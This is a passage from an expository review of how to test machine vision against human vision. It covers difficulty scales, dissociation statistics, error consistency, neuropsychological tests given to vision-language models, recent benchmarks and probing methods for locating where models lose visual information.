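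The remaining rule is to fit the task to each system. Ullman and colleagues cropped photographs until most people could no longer recognise them and measured how sharply recognition fell at the last step. The fall averaged 0.71 for people and 0.14 for machine vision, but the crops were chosen at the limit of human recognition. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020), in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, instead searched for the smallest crops a network could recognise, and its fall was 0.99. Choosing crops on either side of the network's 50% threshold guarantees some fall, but not one this large.

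Funke and colleagues recommend five checks:

- Isolate the property under study from the other differences between people and machines.
- Make the testing conditions as equivalent as possible.
- Distinguish a mechanism that is sufficient for a task from one that is necessary.
- Test whether the result extends to other images and tasks.
- Resist the assumption that a machine solves a task as a person would.

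Their experiment on closed contours shows why a pass needs as much scrutiny as a failure. They trained ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, to decide whether an image contained a closed outline among distracting line fragments. People scored 88% and the network 99.95%. Psychologists think people do this by joining up the contour across the image, but the network's accuracy fell almost to chance after some changes to the width or colour of the lines. Another network, which could use only patches of 33 by 33 pixels, still reached nearly 90%. It could exploit an unintended cue, because the distracting fragments had no short edges and a short edge with a free end therefore usually meant the contour was open.

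A tester who used this task to test grouping would therefore have concluded that grouping was intact in a network that cannot group anything beyond 33 pixels. ResNet-50 handled short distracting fragments that caused the patch network to fail, so it did not rely heavily on the same cue, but how it solved the task remained unclear.

Firestone gives judging whether two shapes are the same as an example of a failure that remains under his rules. Kim and colleagues trained nine convolutional networks on abstract shape problems, and all nine performed at or near chance on this one. But those networks had at most six layers. Funke and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, already trained on photographs, on 28,000 images and got high accuracy on every problem in the set. The failure was therefore specific to particular small networks and their training, not general to feedforward networks. However, Biscione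 and colleagues note that networks often struggle with the task when the test shapes differ in style from the training shapes, so a network that succeeds may have learned the relation for only one kind of shape.

A defender of the model could blame any failure on a performance limitation, so that explanation needs independent evidence. The tester should name the limitation, remove it and show that performance recovers. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, Buckner warns critics against anthropofabulation, his term for scoring machines against an inflated idea of what people can do.

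### Human difficulty as a scale

A tester needs a common scale to match difficulty across kinds of image. Distortion settings don't supply one, because there is no obvious way to compare an amount of blur with an amount of noise. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (March 2026), Xu, Dickens and colleagues proposed defining how unfamiliar an image is by how much harder it is for people. They used existing data in which people sorted images into 16 object categories, with four people for each of 65 combinations of distortion type and strength.

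Their score is the drop in human accuracy, measured in units of the normal variation between people:

score = (mean log-odds on distorted images − mean log-odds on undistorted images) ÷ standard deviation of the log-odds on undistorted images.

The log-odds of an accuracy p is ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), which stretches differences near 100%. On undistorted images, the mean log-odds was 2.14, or about 89% correct, and the standard deviation was 0.28. A distortion that lowered the mean log-odds to zero, which is 50% correct, would score −2.14 ÷ 0.28, or about −7.6.

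Xu and colleagues used a clustering method to split the conditions into four groups: reference, near, far and extreme. People were at chance in the extreme group, so Xu and colleagues recommend leaving it out of comparisons. People's errors resembled each other more within a difficulty group than within a distortion type. Many earlier studies averaged over all strengths of one distortion, and this result is a good reason not to.

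Xu and colleagues then compared the errors of 31 models with those of people. Convolutional networks made more human-like errors than vision transformers in the near group, and the order reversed in the far group. Vision-language models were the most consistently human-like across both groups, but no model agreed with people nearly as well as people agreed with each other. The model families were loosely defined. Most of the vision-language models were versions of CLIP, which matches images to captions and does not answer questions, and the "transformers" included EfficientNet, a convolutional network. The models also differed in training data, and Xu and colleagues say it is unclear how much of the pattern comes from architecture.

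The scale measures difficulty for people, which is not the same as unfamiliarity to a model. People's accuracy on sketches did not differ significantly from their accuracy on undistorted images, at a threshold of 0.01. Sketches therefore rank as barely unfamiliar on this scale, although they are plainly out of distribution for a network trained only on photographs. A tester can use the scale to match difficulty but still has to find out what data the model was trained on.

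### Testing whether a failure is selective

A selective failure is an interaction between task and image type, in which changing the image type hurts one task more than the other. Suppose a network has these percentages correct.

| | Photographs | Drawings |
|---|---|---|
| Naming objects | 90 | 50 |
| Matching shapes | 85 | 80 |

Naming falls by 40 points and matching by 5, so the interaction is 35 points. The tester has to check directly whether that 35-point difference is statistically significant. A significant fall in naming and a non-significant fall in matching don't establish the interaction, because two falls of similar size can differ in significance.

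Scores near the top or bottom of the scale make interactions hard to interpret. If a model scores 100% on photographs because the task is so easy, its ability can decline considerably before its score drops. If it is already guessing, its score cannot fall further. The direction of an interaction can also depend on the units. A fall from 98% to 90% is smaller in percentage points than a fall from 70% to 50%, but twice as large in log-odds (1.69 against 0.85). This problem does not arise when drawings lower one score and raise the other, because a change of units that preserves the order of the scores cannot turn a rise into a fall.

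Neuropsychologists have a related problem when they compare one patient with a small group of healthy people. The usual approach was to convert the patient's score to a number of standard deviations from the control mean and look it up in a table of the normal distribution. With few controls this exaggerates how unusual the patient is, because the mean and standard deviation are themselves uncertain. The psychologist John Crawford and his colleague David Howell recommended a modified t-test instead:

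t = (case's score − control mean) ÷ (control standard deviation × √(1 + 1/n)),

where n is the number of controls and the test has n − 1 degrees of freedom. Crawford and the statistician Paul Garthwaite later set out criteria for a dissociation. The case must score significantly below the controls on one task and not on the other, and the gap between the case's two scores must also be significantly larger than the gap in the controls. Without the last condition, a patient just below the cut-off on one task and just above it on the other would count as a dissociation.

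The tests apply equally well to a network. Suppose a developer trains a network further on photographs alone and wants to know whether this selectively harmed its ability to name drawings. Ten copies without the extra training serve as controls.

| | Control mean | Control standard deviation | Case | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming drawings | 80 | 5 | 66 | −2.67 |
| Naming photographs | 90 | 4 | 86 | −0.95 |

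With nine degrees of freedom, t has to be beyond ±2.26 for significance at the 5% level, so the case is impaired on drawings and not detectably on photographs. For the gap, the case lost 14 points on drawings and 4 on photographs relative to the controls, a difference of 10. When both scores are on the same scale, the test divides this by

√((5² + 4² − 2 × 5 × 4 × r) × (1 + 1/10)),

where r is the correlation between the two scores among the controls. If r is 0.6, t is −2.31 and the dissociation just meets the criteria. If r is zero, t is −1.49 and it does not. Ten controls give only a rough estimate of r, so a result this close needs more copies. For tasks on different scales, Crawford and Garthwaite have a version that first standardises the scores.

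### What to use as a control group

Retrained copies were suitable controls in that example because the question was whether one network had lost something that others like it still had, but they would not be suitable for the original photograph network. If every copy names about 40% of drawings correctly, a network that scores 40% is typical, so the test finds no impairment even though the network fails on most drawings. Comparing the network with its copies would show only whether the failure is a regular result of the design and training or an accident of one run.

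Networks with other architectures help to show whether the failure depends on the design. Many of them learned from the same images, however, so their shared failures are not fully independent evidence. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, compared sixteen convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, and found that they tended to fail on the same images. Retraining a large commercial VLM is rarely affordable, so other released models are often the only artificial controls available.

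Human results can show that a test is solvable and how hard its levels are, but they cannot show that a model has lost anything, because the model never had a human visual system. People's habits and knowledge also affect the comparison. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* points out that people cannot set aside what they know about a scene and that an algorithm does not tire over many trials. A model's advantage late in a long session may therefore be due only to human fatigue.

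### Testing whether a failure is consistent

A consistent failure should recur on new images of the same kind. The strength of the evidence for this depends on the number of different objects tested, not the number of trials. Suppose a tester shows ten drawings in a hundred positions each, and the model always fails on three drawings and succeeds on the rest. It scores 70% over 1,000 trials. The margin of error is about 3 points if the trials are treated as independent, but about 28 points if the ten drawings are treated as the sample. The larger margin is more appropriate if the claim is about drawings in general.

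Repeating a test with different random seeds means training the same design again from other starting values. This helps because random variation alone can produce striking cases, as Juola and Plunkett found with their damaged copies. A fixed network with no random component will return the same answer for the same image, so running it again is pointless.

For a VLM, the tester should also reword the question and swap the order of the answer options. This can help locate a fault as well as confirm it. An encoder that receives only the image produces the same output whatever the question. If a model with such an encoder names 85% of a set of drawings correctly under one wording and 40% under another, the encoder's output contained enough information to name 85% of them, and the loss under the worse wording must have occurred after the encoder. The tester should check the better wording on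 new images, since the best of many wordings may have scored well partly by luck.

Similar accuracies do not show that two wordings, seeds or models fail on the same images. Error consistency measures this. Geirhos and colleagues record only whether each observer was right or wrong on each image and then compute Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement).

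Observed agreement is the proportion of images on which both observers are right or both are wrong. Expected agreement is the proportion on which they would agree, given their accuracies, if their errors were independent. Suppose model A is right on 80% of images and model B on 70%. By chance, both would be right on 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 of the images and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, so expected agreement is 0.62. If they actually agree on 80%, kappa is (0.80 − 0.62) ÷ (1 − 0.62) = 0.18 ÷ 0.38, or about 0.47.

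| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 65 | 15 |
| A wrong | 5 | 15 |

The models fail together on 15 images, when independent errors would give 6.

Kappa is zero when errors are independent and 1 when they coincide completely, but it can't reach 1 if the models' accuracies differ. Models A and B can agree on at most 90% of images, because A is right on at least 10% that B gets wrong. Their kappa therefore can't exceed 0.28 ÷ 0.38, or about 0.74. If one model is right on every image, kappa is zero whenever the other makes any errors, and undefined if it makes none. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, therefore advise against taking kappa at face value when accuracies are very different or close to the floor or ceiling.

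They also give kappa a more intuitive meaning. Suppose one observer copies some of the other's results and responds independently the rest of the time. If their accuracies are equal, kappa equals the proportion copied. If the accuracies differ, the proportion depends on who copies whom. In the example, B would have to copy 56% of A's results, or A would have to copy 43% of B's. Kappa again equals the proportion copied when the observer being copied is right half the time, so Klein and colleagues recommend choosing images on which people, the reference observers, score 50%.

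Kappa estimates are also noisy. Klein and colleagues estimate their uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means resampling the original images many times, with repeats allowed, and recalculating kappa each time. In simulations with a true kappa of 0.5, the 95% interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 images. When they applied the method to published comparisons, the gap between people and networks remained, but many differences between networks were not statistically significant.

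In the original study, Geirhos and colleagues found an average kappa of 0.331 between people and 0.068 between people and ResNet-50 on images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. ResNet-50 and CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the primate visual system, had a kappa of 0.711 with each other. *LAION-C* reports higher values between models and people, from 0.15 to 0.45, on its own images.

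Such figures need a human baseline, because people also disagree with each other. In *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of visual grouping, kappa between pairs of people averaged 0.489 but ranged from 0.150 to 0.812. But disagreement among people doesn't always explain low agreement with models. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), four models chose between two categories, and even on images that all the participants classified the same way, the models agreed with them only 45.3% to 54.5% of the time, which is about chance.

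Kappa does not reflect which wrong answer an observer gave. Two models that both fail on a drawing of a jug count as agreeing even if one answers "kettle" and the other "elephant". Xu and colleagues therefore also measured misclassification agreement, which is kappa computed on the labels two observers gave to the images they both got wrong. On low-contrast images, people agreed strongly about which images were hard but much less about what they mistook the objects for.

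### Why shared errors do not identify a stage

If two models fail on the same images far more often than their accuracies predict, their errors are not independent. Some property of the images, such as a missing texture or an unusual outline, affects both models similarly. Similar reasoning applies when one model scores 70% with each of two prompt wordings. If kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is high, the model tends to fail on the same images with both wordings. If kappa is near zero, its errors depend more on the wording or on chance than on the image.

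But models with faults in different stages can make exactly the same errors. Suppose two networks choose between "mug" and "kettle". Network A's features record only surface properties. Network B's features also record outline, but its readout ignores that information. Given 50 drawings of mugs and 50 of kettles, both networks answer "mug" every time, so they get every mug right and every kettle wrong. Expected agreement is 0.5 and observed agreement is 1, so kappa is 1. Retraining the readout would repair network B but not network A, whose features don't record outline.

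Geirhos and colleagues treat similar errors as necessary but not sufficient for a shared strategy. They illustrate this with Quicksort and Mergesort, two programs that put a list in the same order by different methods. But systems with the same strategy need not make similar errors if the errors come from random noise. Two copies of one network with independent noise added at the same stage could fail on different images and have a kappa near zero, although the fault is identical. Geirhos and colleagues found high error consistency between networks in general, but they also cite evidence that networks of the same design, trained from different seeds, often differ substantially inside.

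## Clinical vision tests given to vision-language models

*Visual Language Models show widespread visual deficits on neuropsychological tests* (Tangtartharakul and Storrs, 2025) is the fullest attempt to diagnose models from their answers alone. The researchers gave three commercial VLMs the kind of tests a neurologist might give a stroke patient. The models named objects about as well as healthy adults but did badly on tasks that look much simpler, such as judging whether two lines have the same length. The study first appeared as a preprint, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published it in 2026.

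### The tests

Tangtartharakul and Storrs tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro between August and November 2024, when all three were among the best models available. They used 51 tests with 1,586 stimuli. Twenty-two tests came from the MindSet: Vision toolbox, and the other 29 came from clinical and research batteries. Of those 29, 15 came from the Birmingham Object Recognition Battery (BORB), whose tasks range from comparing line lengths to naming drawings. Another 11 came from the Leuven Perceptual Organization Screening Test (L-POST), which tests grouping and the separation of a figure from its background, mostly with abstract figures. The rest included the Hooper Visual Organization Test, in which patients name an object from a picture of its scattered pieces.

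In one low-level test, from the BORB, the model is shown two black lines, one above the other, and must decide whether they are parallel. In a mid-level test from the same battery, three capital letters overlap, and the model gets the point only if it names all three. In a high-level test from MindSet, the model must name a familiar object from a white outline on a black background, without texture or shading.

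Tangtartharakul and Storrs sent each trial to the model as a separate request, so earlier trials could not influence later ones. The prompt required a definite answer even if the model was unsure. Published norms for healthy adults existed for 24 of the tests, and the researchers recruited 60 adults online for the other 27.

### The results

Clinicians usually call a score impaired when it falls more than two standard deviations below the mean of healthy adults. By this standard, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were impaired on 18 of 50 tests and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 16. These counts exclude the Hooper test, whose norms have no standard deviation. If scores followed a normal distribution, a typical healthy adult would score below this cutoff on about one test in 50. But the standard is strict on tests where healthy adults rarely make mistakes. If they average 98% with a standard deviation of one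 point, a model that scores 95% counts as impaired.

Tangtartharakul and Storrs compared the levels using each model's accuracy relative to the human norm, where zero means the model did as well as people. The models slightly exceeded people on high-level tests. Their relative scores were 0.39 lower on low-level tests and 0.32 lower on mid-level tests, and the low and mid levels did not differ significantly. When the tests were divided more finely into nine abilities, the largest gap was 0.70, between plain recognition of objects, letters and shapes, and tests that involved overlap or occlusion.

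The three models had similar profiles across the 51 tests, with a rank correlation above 0.79 between every pair. The pattern is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one training run. But the correlation compares scores on whole tests, so it doesn't show that the models failed on the same images. Even failures on the same images would not identify which processing stage was impaired.

### From a failed low-level test to a faulty low-level stage

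The labels "low", "mid" and "high" do not justify concluding that the models' early stages are faulty, because they describe where vision scientists think the human brain does most of the processing. A task that depends on early visual cortex in a person may depend on a quite different part of a VLM. Tangtartharakul and Storrs assigned the labels from the test designers' intentions, their own judgement and an informal poll of 11 vision scientists, and they caution that the labels are not ground truth.

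In the length test, the model saw two lines in separate images and had to decide whether they were the same length. The encoder usually processes each image on its own, so the language model has to compare the lines. Six of the seven low-level tests, all except the parallel lines test, require this kind of comparison between images. Failures on these tests could therefore come from one of the last stages in the model.

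The answer formats also differed between levels. The following counts are from the study's list of tests.

| Level | Tests | Naming | Matching, same/different or yes/no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Mid | 27 | 12 | 15 |
| High | 17 | 10 | 7 |

All ten high-level naming tests belong to the plain-recognition group, which beat the low-level group by 0.46. That result cannot separate the difficulty of judging lines from that of making comparisons. The seven other high-level tests, which include matching objects across viewpoints and deciding which objects belong together, form two groups of five and two. Neither group differed significantly from the low-level group. With so few tests, a real difference could easily have gone undetected, but the evidence that low-level vision is specifically worse depends heavily on the naming tests.

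Guessing has the opposite effect, because it yields about 50% on a two-option test and almost nothing on a naming test. Dividing by human accuracy does not remove this difference, so the relative scores probably understate how badly the models did on two-option tests.

Some of the mid-level results are also hard to interpret because each L-POST test has only five trials. A model with a true accuracy of 80% would get three or fewer right about a quarter of the time. All three models scored below chance on an L-POST test of hidden contours, but with three options per trial, a model that guessed would score below chance 46% of the time. The study's supplement also gives a single prompt for all eleven L-POST tests, which describes a search for a figure embedded in a larger one. That wording doesn't suit a task such as matching textures by orientation, so if the models received it, it may have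 caused some of their failures.

In five of the mid-level tests, a high score means agreement with a typical human preference. One of them shows a square partly covering a circle, and the model has to choose which of two other images resembles it more. Both images show the shapes apart, but the circle is whole in one and has a bite missing in the other. People tend to choose the whole circle, because they see the original circle as continuing behind the square, so this counts as correct. All three models scored below chance over 30 trials, choosing the bitten circle more often. That image is arguably the better match to what is visible, so the low scores aren't evidence that the models failed to register the shapes.

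The overlapping letters are much better evidence, because Tangtartharakul and Storrs also presented triplets of letters side by side, with the same font, task and scoring rule. The models matched people on the separated letters, but their accuracy fell considerably when the letters overlapped. A misunderstood instruction or a missing name cannot explain this selective failure, which also occurred with simple geometric shapes.

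Since the models named outlines and silhouettes about as well as people, every stage must have carried enough information about outlines to support that accuracy. This rules out an encoder that lost lines altogether. The features may still be too coarse for fine comparisons, naming may bypass the stage that the comparisons need, or the comparison itself may fail. If the features are too coarse, the models' errors in judging length should be concentrated on nearly equal lines, but the study has only one accuracy score per test, which is not enough to check this. Tangtartharakul and Storrs could not examine the models' internal activity because the companies keep the models closed, and they recommend that future work use open models.

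They acknowledge the uneven formats and small number of trials. They used one fixed prompt for each type of task, to stay close to clinical practice and avoid tuning the wording to get a particular result. They accept that other prompts might have produced different scores.

### Captions and binding

Tangtartharakul and Storrs suggest that the deficits come from training on images paired with text from the web. Captions usually name the objects in a picture, but they rarely describe how long a line is or exactly where it lies. This fits the contrast between familiar and abstract material. The models could match two drawings of spoons, perhaps because both could be called "spoon", but they did poorly at deciding whether the gaps in two circles were in the same place, which has no comparable name. They may also have done poorly because the abstract shapes were out of distribution.

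Their other suggestion is the binding problem, the difficulty of keeping track of which features belong to which object when representing several objects at once. A system that represents a red square and a blue circle only as the list "red, blue, square, circle" cannot distinguish them from a blue square and a red circle. Overlapping letters make this problem acute because the model has to assign every stroke to the right letter.

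Poor binding is a less natural explanation for the failures with lines. To decide whether two lines are parallel, a model needs only the two orientations, not which line has which, so an unbound list would be enough unless the two values also blur together. The number of objects can't be the whole problem either, since the models handled three letters side by side.

In *Vision language models are blind*, Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (2024) tested four commercial VLMs on seven simple tasks, including counting the intersections of two line graphs, deciding whether two circles touch, identifying a circled letter in a word and following coloured paths on a subway map. The models averaged 58% accuracy, compared with 24% for guessing, and the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 78%. The researchers did not measure human accuracy but expected it to be 100%. Models designed to reason at length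 before answering did no better than ordinary ones.

Many of the failures disappeared when the shapes or letters were further apart, and with much more space between them some models reached nearly 100% accuracy. The models could count separate circles but not overlapping ones, and they could read a word and recognise a red circle but often could not tell which letter the circle surrounded. Interference between neighbouring objects predicts this pattern, as does coarse spatial information, which would blur nearby edges together but leave distant ones distinct. A shortage of captions that give exact positions does not by itself predict it, because captions are no more likely to give the exact positions of distant circles than of close ones.

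Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues proposed late fusion as an explanation. In most VLMs, the encoder processes the image before the question has any influence, so it cannot focus on the detail the question is about. It might therefore lose the gap between two circles. However, their probes of two small open models suggest that the encoder kept this information and the language model failed to use it.

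Tangtartharakul and Storrs argue that if the deficits arise from learning on human-produced images and text, incremental updates to the same kind of model are unlikely to remove them. The remedies they suggest include training on detailed descriptions of shapes, using a different encoder, retraining the language model to make better use of the encoder's output, and letting the model write code to measure the image.

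### The comparison with patients

Storrs says in the University of Auckland's *Blindspots in AI vision revealed in study* that a person with the models' profile would probably be diagnosed with visual form agnosia, a broad term for difficulty interpreting shapes and patterns. DF, the patient who could not describe the shape of a rectangle, is a well-known case. But people with form agnosia usually have trouble recognising objects too, and the models did not.

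Storrs also mentions rare case reports of patients who recognise real objects but struggle to identify geometric shapes or to separate two overlapping ones. This is closer to the models' profile, especially on overlap, but the models had no trouble naming single geometric shapes. They also recognised objects from outlines and silhouettes, while a patient looking at a real object can use colour, texture and depth. Such a patient might recognise a lemon by its colour and surface even if her perception of shape were severely impaired. A model that names a silhouette has to use the shape in some way, although it may rely on a few distinctive parts.

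The rarity of the profile in people suggests that brain damage seldom impairs simple judgements of shape without also impairing recognition. This rarity gives no reason to expect the same of a network that learned from captions and never needed vision to guide movement. Tangtartharakul and Storrs similarly argue that people learn to see by moving around in the world, which may make them good at judging unfamiliar lines and shapes without special training.

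### Results from newer models

Nobody appears to have published results from the full set of 51 tests on models from 2026, so the evidence about newer models comes from similar tasks. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, January 2026) tested models on 388 questions designed to need little language. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7%, compared with 94.1% for adults. It scored 54.4% on matching objects to their shadows (people scored 100%) and 13.2% on following lines to their ends (people scored 89.5%). *KidVis* (2026), another benchmark of child-level tasks from the same month, found that larger models were not consistently better.

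The newer models' profiles look less alike than those of 2024. On *BabyVision*, GPT-5.2 scored 31.6% at following lines, compared with 13.2% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, but only 9.4% at finding the item that differed from the rest, compared with Gemini's 56.3%. A single resource could not produce this crossed pattern. However, the test has only about 18 questions per category (388 questions in 22 categories), so the difference in following lines could easily be chance.

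Chen and colleagues think that part of the problem is a "verbalization bottleneck". People often solve such puzzles by drawing on the page, while a VLM has to put its solution into words. When the researchers let image-generating models draw their answers, the models showed promise at following lines and at fine discrimination but were still unreliable. If the bottleneck is real, a VLM may give a wrong answer in words even when it has adequate visual information. The comparison doesn't isolate the bottleneck's effect, because the image generators were different models from the VLMs.

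*An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026) found an even wider gap between models and people. GPT-5.5 solved 9 of the 85 problems, which included counting the separate regions in a drawing, and scored zero on 11 of the 17 tasks. Claude Fable 5 solved three problems. Three people averaged 96.1%. Each task had only five problems, so the scores on individual tasks are very rough, but the overall difference is far too large to be chance.

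GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, did much better on a broad set of existing benchmarks. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026) compared it with five other leading models and with published human scores.

| | GPT-6 Astra | Five other models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained discrimination | 86.1 | 64.0–77.0 | 96.5 |
| Counting | 82.7 | 69.6–80.3 | 94.0 |
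| Two-dimensional spatial reasoning | 96.0 | 79.3–89.1 | 95.8 |
| Visual recognition | 77.0 | 69.6–72.7 | 98.9 |

GPT-6 Astra does not show the 2024 pattern of good recognition and poor elementary vision in these results. It matched people on spatial reasoning, and its largest shortfall in the table was in recognition. Some of this difference must be due to the choice of tests, since naming an isolated drawing is easier than many tasks in modern recognition benchmarks. Rasheed and colleagues included both *BabyVision* and the 2024 test of circles and lines but combined them with other benchmarks, so their scores do not show how much GPT-6 Astra improved on either test.

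GPT-6 Astra did much worse on *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a harder benchmark from November made up of 2,876 questions that three people had each answered correctly. It came first of eight models with 65.6%, but it scored 27.5% on counting, 55 points below its counting score in September. Such scores depend heavily on which questions are selected. Su and colleagues removed questions that models already answered reliably, which exaggerates the deficit. However, their scoring was generous, because a model got credit if any of three attempts was correct. An overall score of 65.6% is therefore compatible with an average accuracy per attempt as low as 21.9%.

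The best model tested in late 2026 therefore remained below human level at counting and fine discrimination. The models tested in January were still very poor at following lines. It is not known whether current models can reliably compare the length or orientation of two isolated lines, as in the BORB. Roboflow's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, a company leaderboard, listed the still newer models GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon in November 2026.

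A modern model may also pass an elementary test by using extra reasoning or tools. Rasheed and colleagues found that extra reasoning improved spatial scores and that tools improved counting, for instance when the system marked each object before counting the marks. A model that runs code on the image can measure two lines directly from the pixels, so its success does not show whether the encoder recorded their lengths. To draw conclusions about the visual stages, a tester has to switch such tools off, or at least report the scores with and without them.

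## Reading information out of each stage with probes

Tangtartharakul and Storrs tested closed models, so they could see only the models' answers. With an open model, a researcher can record the activity at every stage and check whether it contained the answer that the model failed to give. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier or regressor trained on a stage's activity, with the model frozen, to test what information can be recovered from it.

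### The procedure

1. Freeze the model, so that nothing in it changes from here on.
2. Show it images with known answers and record the vectors at the stage of interest.
3. Train the probe to predict the fact that the model gets wrong, such as the position of a point on a chart, from those vectors.
4. Test the probe on images that were not in its training set.
5. Ask the model the same question about the same test images and compare the scores.

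The simplest probe is linear. Given a vector h, it computes a score for each possible answer as Wh + b and picks the answer with the highest score. Training adjusts only W and b.

Average scores can mislead at the last step. Suppose the model answers 60 of 100 two-option questions correctly and the probe answers 80 correctly. All 20 of the probe's errors might fall among the 40 questions the model got wrong. The probe would then be right on 20 of those 40, which is no better than guessing, so its 20-point lead would not be evidence that the probed stage contained the answers the model missed. The researcher should therefore also report the probe's accuracy on the questions the model got wrong.

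If the probe does well on those images, the information was present at that stage and the fault lies later. In a VLM, this separates encoder failures, where the information is already missing from the encoder's output, from language-side failures, where the encoder passes the information on but the connector or the language model loses it or fails to turn it into the right words.

### Transcribing coloured grids

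In *Grid2Matrix*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave VLMs a task that needs almost no knowledge of the world. The image is a square grid of solid-coloured cells, and the prompt assigns a number to each colour, such as 0 for white, 1 for red and 2 for blue. The model has to write out the grid as rows of numbers. The image is always 512 by 512 pixels, so adding cells makes each one smaller. With three colours, guessing gets a third of the cells right.

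For the probes, Zhang and colleagues used two open models, Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B, whose encoders divide the image into 32 by 32 patches. They took the map of vectors at the end of the encoder, before the connector merges neighbouring patches, and resized it so that each cell of the grid had one vector. A small network with one hidden layer then predicted each cell's colour from its vector. They trained it on 8,000 grids and tested it on 10,000 more. The table gives the percentage of cells it predicted correctly.

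| Grid | Qwen's own answer | InternVL's own answer | Probe on Qwen's encoder | Probe on InternVL's encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6 | 71.2 | 98.1 | – | – |
| 9 × 9 | 40.0 | 64.8 | – | – |
| 12 × 12 | 35.0 | 35.6 | – | – |
| 20 × 20 | – | – | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| 32 × 32 | – | – | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 48 × 48 | – | – | 72.3 | 98.8 |
| 64 × 64 | – | – | 54.8 | 69.3 |

Both models scored close to chance on 12-by-12 grids, while the probes read 32-by-32 grids perfectly. The models and the probes were never tested on the same grid size, but this probably matters little. The cells of a 12-by-12 grid are more than twice as wide as a patch, so they should be at least as easy for a probe to read as the cells of a 20-by-20 grid.

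Two other results suggest that the errors arise on the language side. When the grids had ten colours instead of three, Qwen's accuracy at 6 by 6 rose from 69.6% to 82.2%, while the probe's accuracy at 48 by 48 fell from 72.3% to 54.4%. If the model's errors came from whatever limits the probe, more colours should have lowered both accuracies. Qwen3-VL-32B, which has the same type of encoder as the 8B model but a larger language model, got 62.4% of cells right at 12 by 12, compared with 35.0% for the 8B model.

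Zhang and colleagues call the gap between probe and model "digital agnosia", but the errors look more like losing one's place while copying than like agnosia. In both open models, accuracy mostly declined towards the right and bottom of the grid, which the model writes later. Zhang and colleagues themselves suggest that a small set of colours produces long repetitive stretches in which the model loses its place.

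### A score below guessing

A probe always gives an answer in the right format, but a VLM may not. Zhang and colleagues also tested commercial models, and GPT-5-mini's cell accuracy fell from 33.7% on 20 by 20 grids to 0.0% on 32 by 32 grids. Guessing would have got about a third of the cells right, so 0.0% across 300 grids of 1,024 cells each is too low to be the collapse towards guessing that they describe. It may instead reflect answers in the wrong format.

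The scoring rule is a better explanation. The scoring program looks for a list of rows. If it cannot find one, it counts the numbers in the answer and gives every cell in the grid a zero unless there are exactly 1,024. The study also limited answers to 2,048 tokens, the units in which a language model writes text. If each number and each comma takes one token, the 32 rows need 32 × 63 = 2,016 tokens, which leaves only 32 for brackets and everything else. The other three commercial models scored between 34% and 39% at this size, so the program must have been able to read many of their answers. It probably could not read GPT-5-mini's, in which case the zero is not evidence about that model's vision.

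Unreadable answers may have affected another result. On 20-by-20 grids, Gemini-3-Pro transcribed 47.3% perfectly and Gemini-3-Flash none, yet Flash had the higher cell accuracy, 87.8% against 84.3%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the larger model applied complex heuristics that fail on dense grids. But they also found that Pro's accuracy fell evenly across the whole grid, as it would if some answers scored zero on every cell. Reporting the proportion of unreadable answers separately would show whether they explain the result.

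Qwen3-VL-8B's two scores on 4-by-4 grids are inconsistent. It got 96.6% of cells correct but never a whole grid. If every grid had at least one error, at most 15 of its 16 cells were correct, so cell accuracy could not have exceeded 93.75%. The two scores may come from different runs or scoring rules. The argument depends on the larger grids, which do not have this problem.

### Charts

In *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models*, Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues (2025) applied the method to scatter plots. They drew 768 plots with 1 to 16 points, each point with its own combination of shape and colour. They asked three open models to count the points and report positions, distances, extremes and averages. All three models counted correctly when there was one point and never when there were 16.

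Linear probes took all the vectors in an encoder layer as input and predicted the coordinates of one object, such as the red square. In the test images, the object appeared at combinations of coordinates that had not occurred in training. The probes scored 100% on all three encoders, while the models' own accuracy on positions ranged from 42% to 92%.

The probes did worse in the language model than in the encoder. With LLaVA-OneVision, their accuracy dropped sharply and never recovered. Tartaglini and colleagues therefore place the main fault at the handoff between the encoder and the language model. They also put the correct coordinates into the prompt, which substantially improved the scores of LLaVA-OneVision and LLaMA-3.2 across the basic tasks. The later reasoning was therefore mostly sound, although LLaMA-3.2 did no better at computing distances.

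The evidence that the handoff itself is faulty is weaker than the evidence that the encoders don't cause the failures. According to the paper, the language-side probes read only the vectors for the question's words. In LLaVA-OneVision and InternVL3, the language model also has vectors for the image, and in LLaMA-3.2 every fourth layer can read the encoder's output again. A drop in what the probes recover from the question's vectors could therefore mean that the information reached the language model but the model didn't transfer it to those vectors.

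### Counting

In *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026) place the fault later, at the point where a quantity becomes a number word. They trained a small VLM from scratch to count characters in text up to 99, but to count black stones on pictures of Go boards only up to 49. The model counted up to 49 stones perfectly but failed from 50 onward, although it could already write the larger numbers.

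Their probe was a linear classifier that predicted whether each patch contained a black stone. The researchers trained it only on boards with up to 49 stones, but when they added up its positive predictions, the total was correct up to 120 stones.

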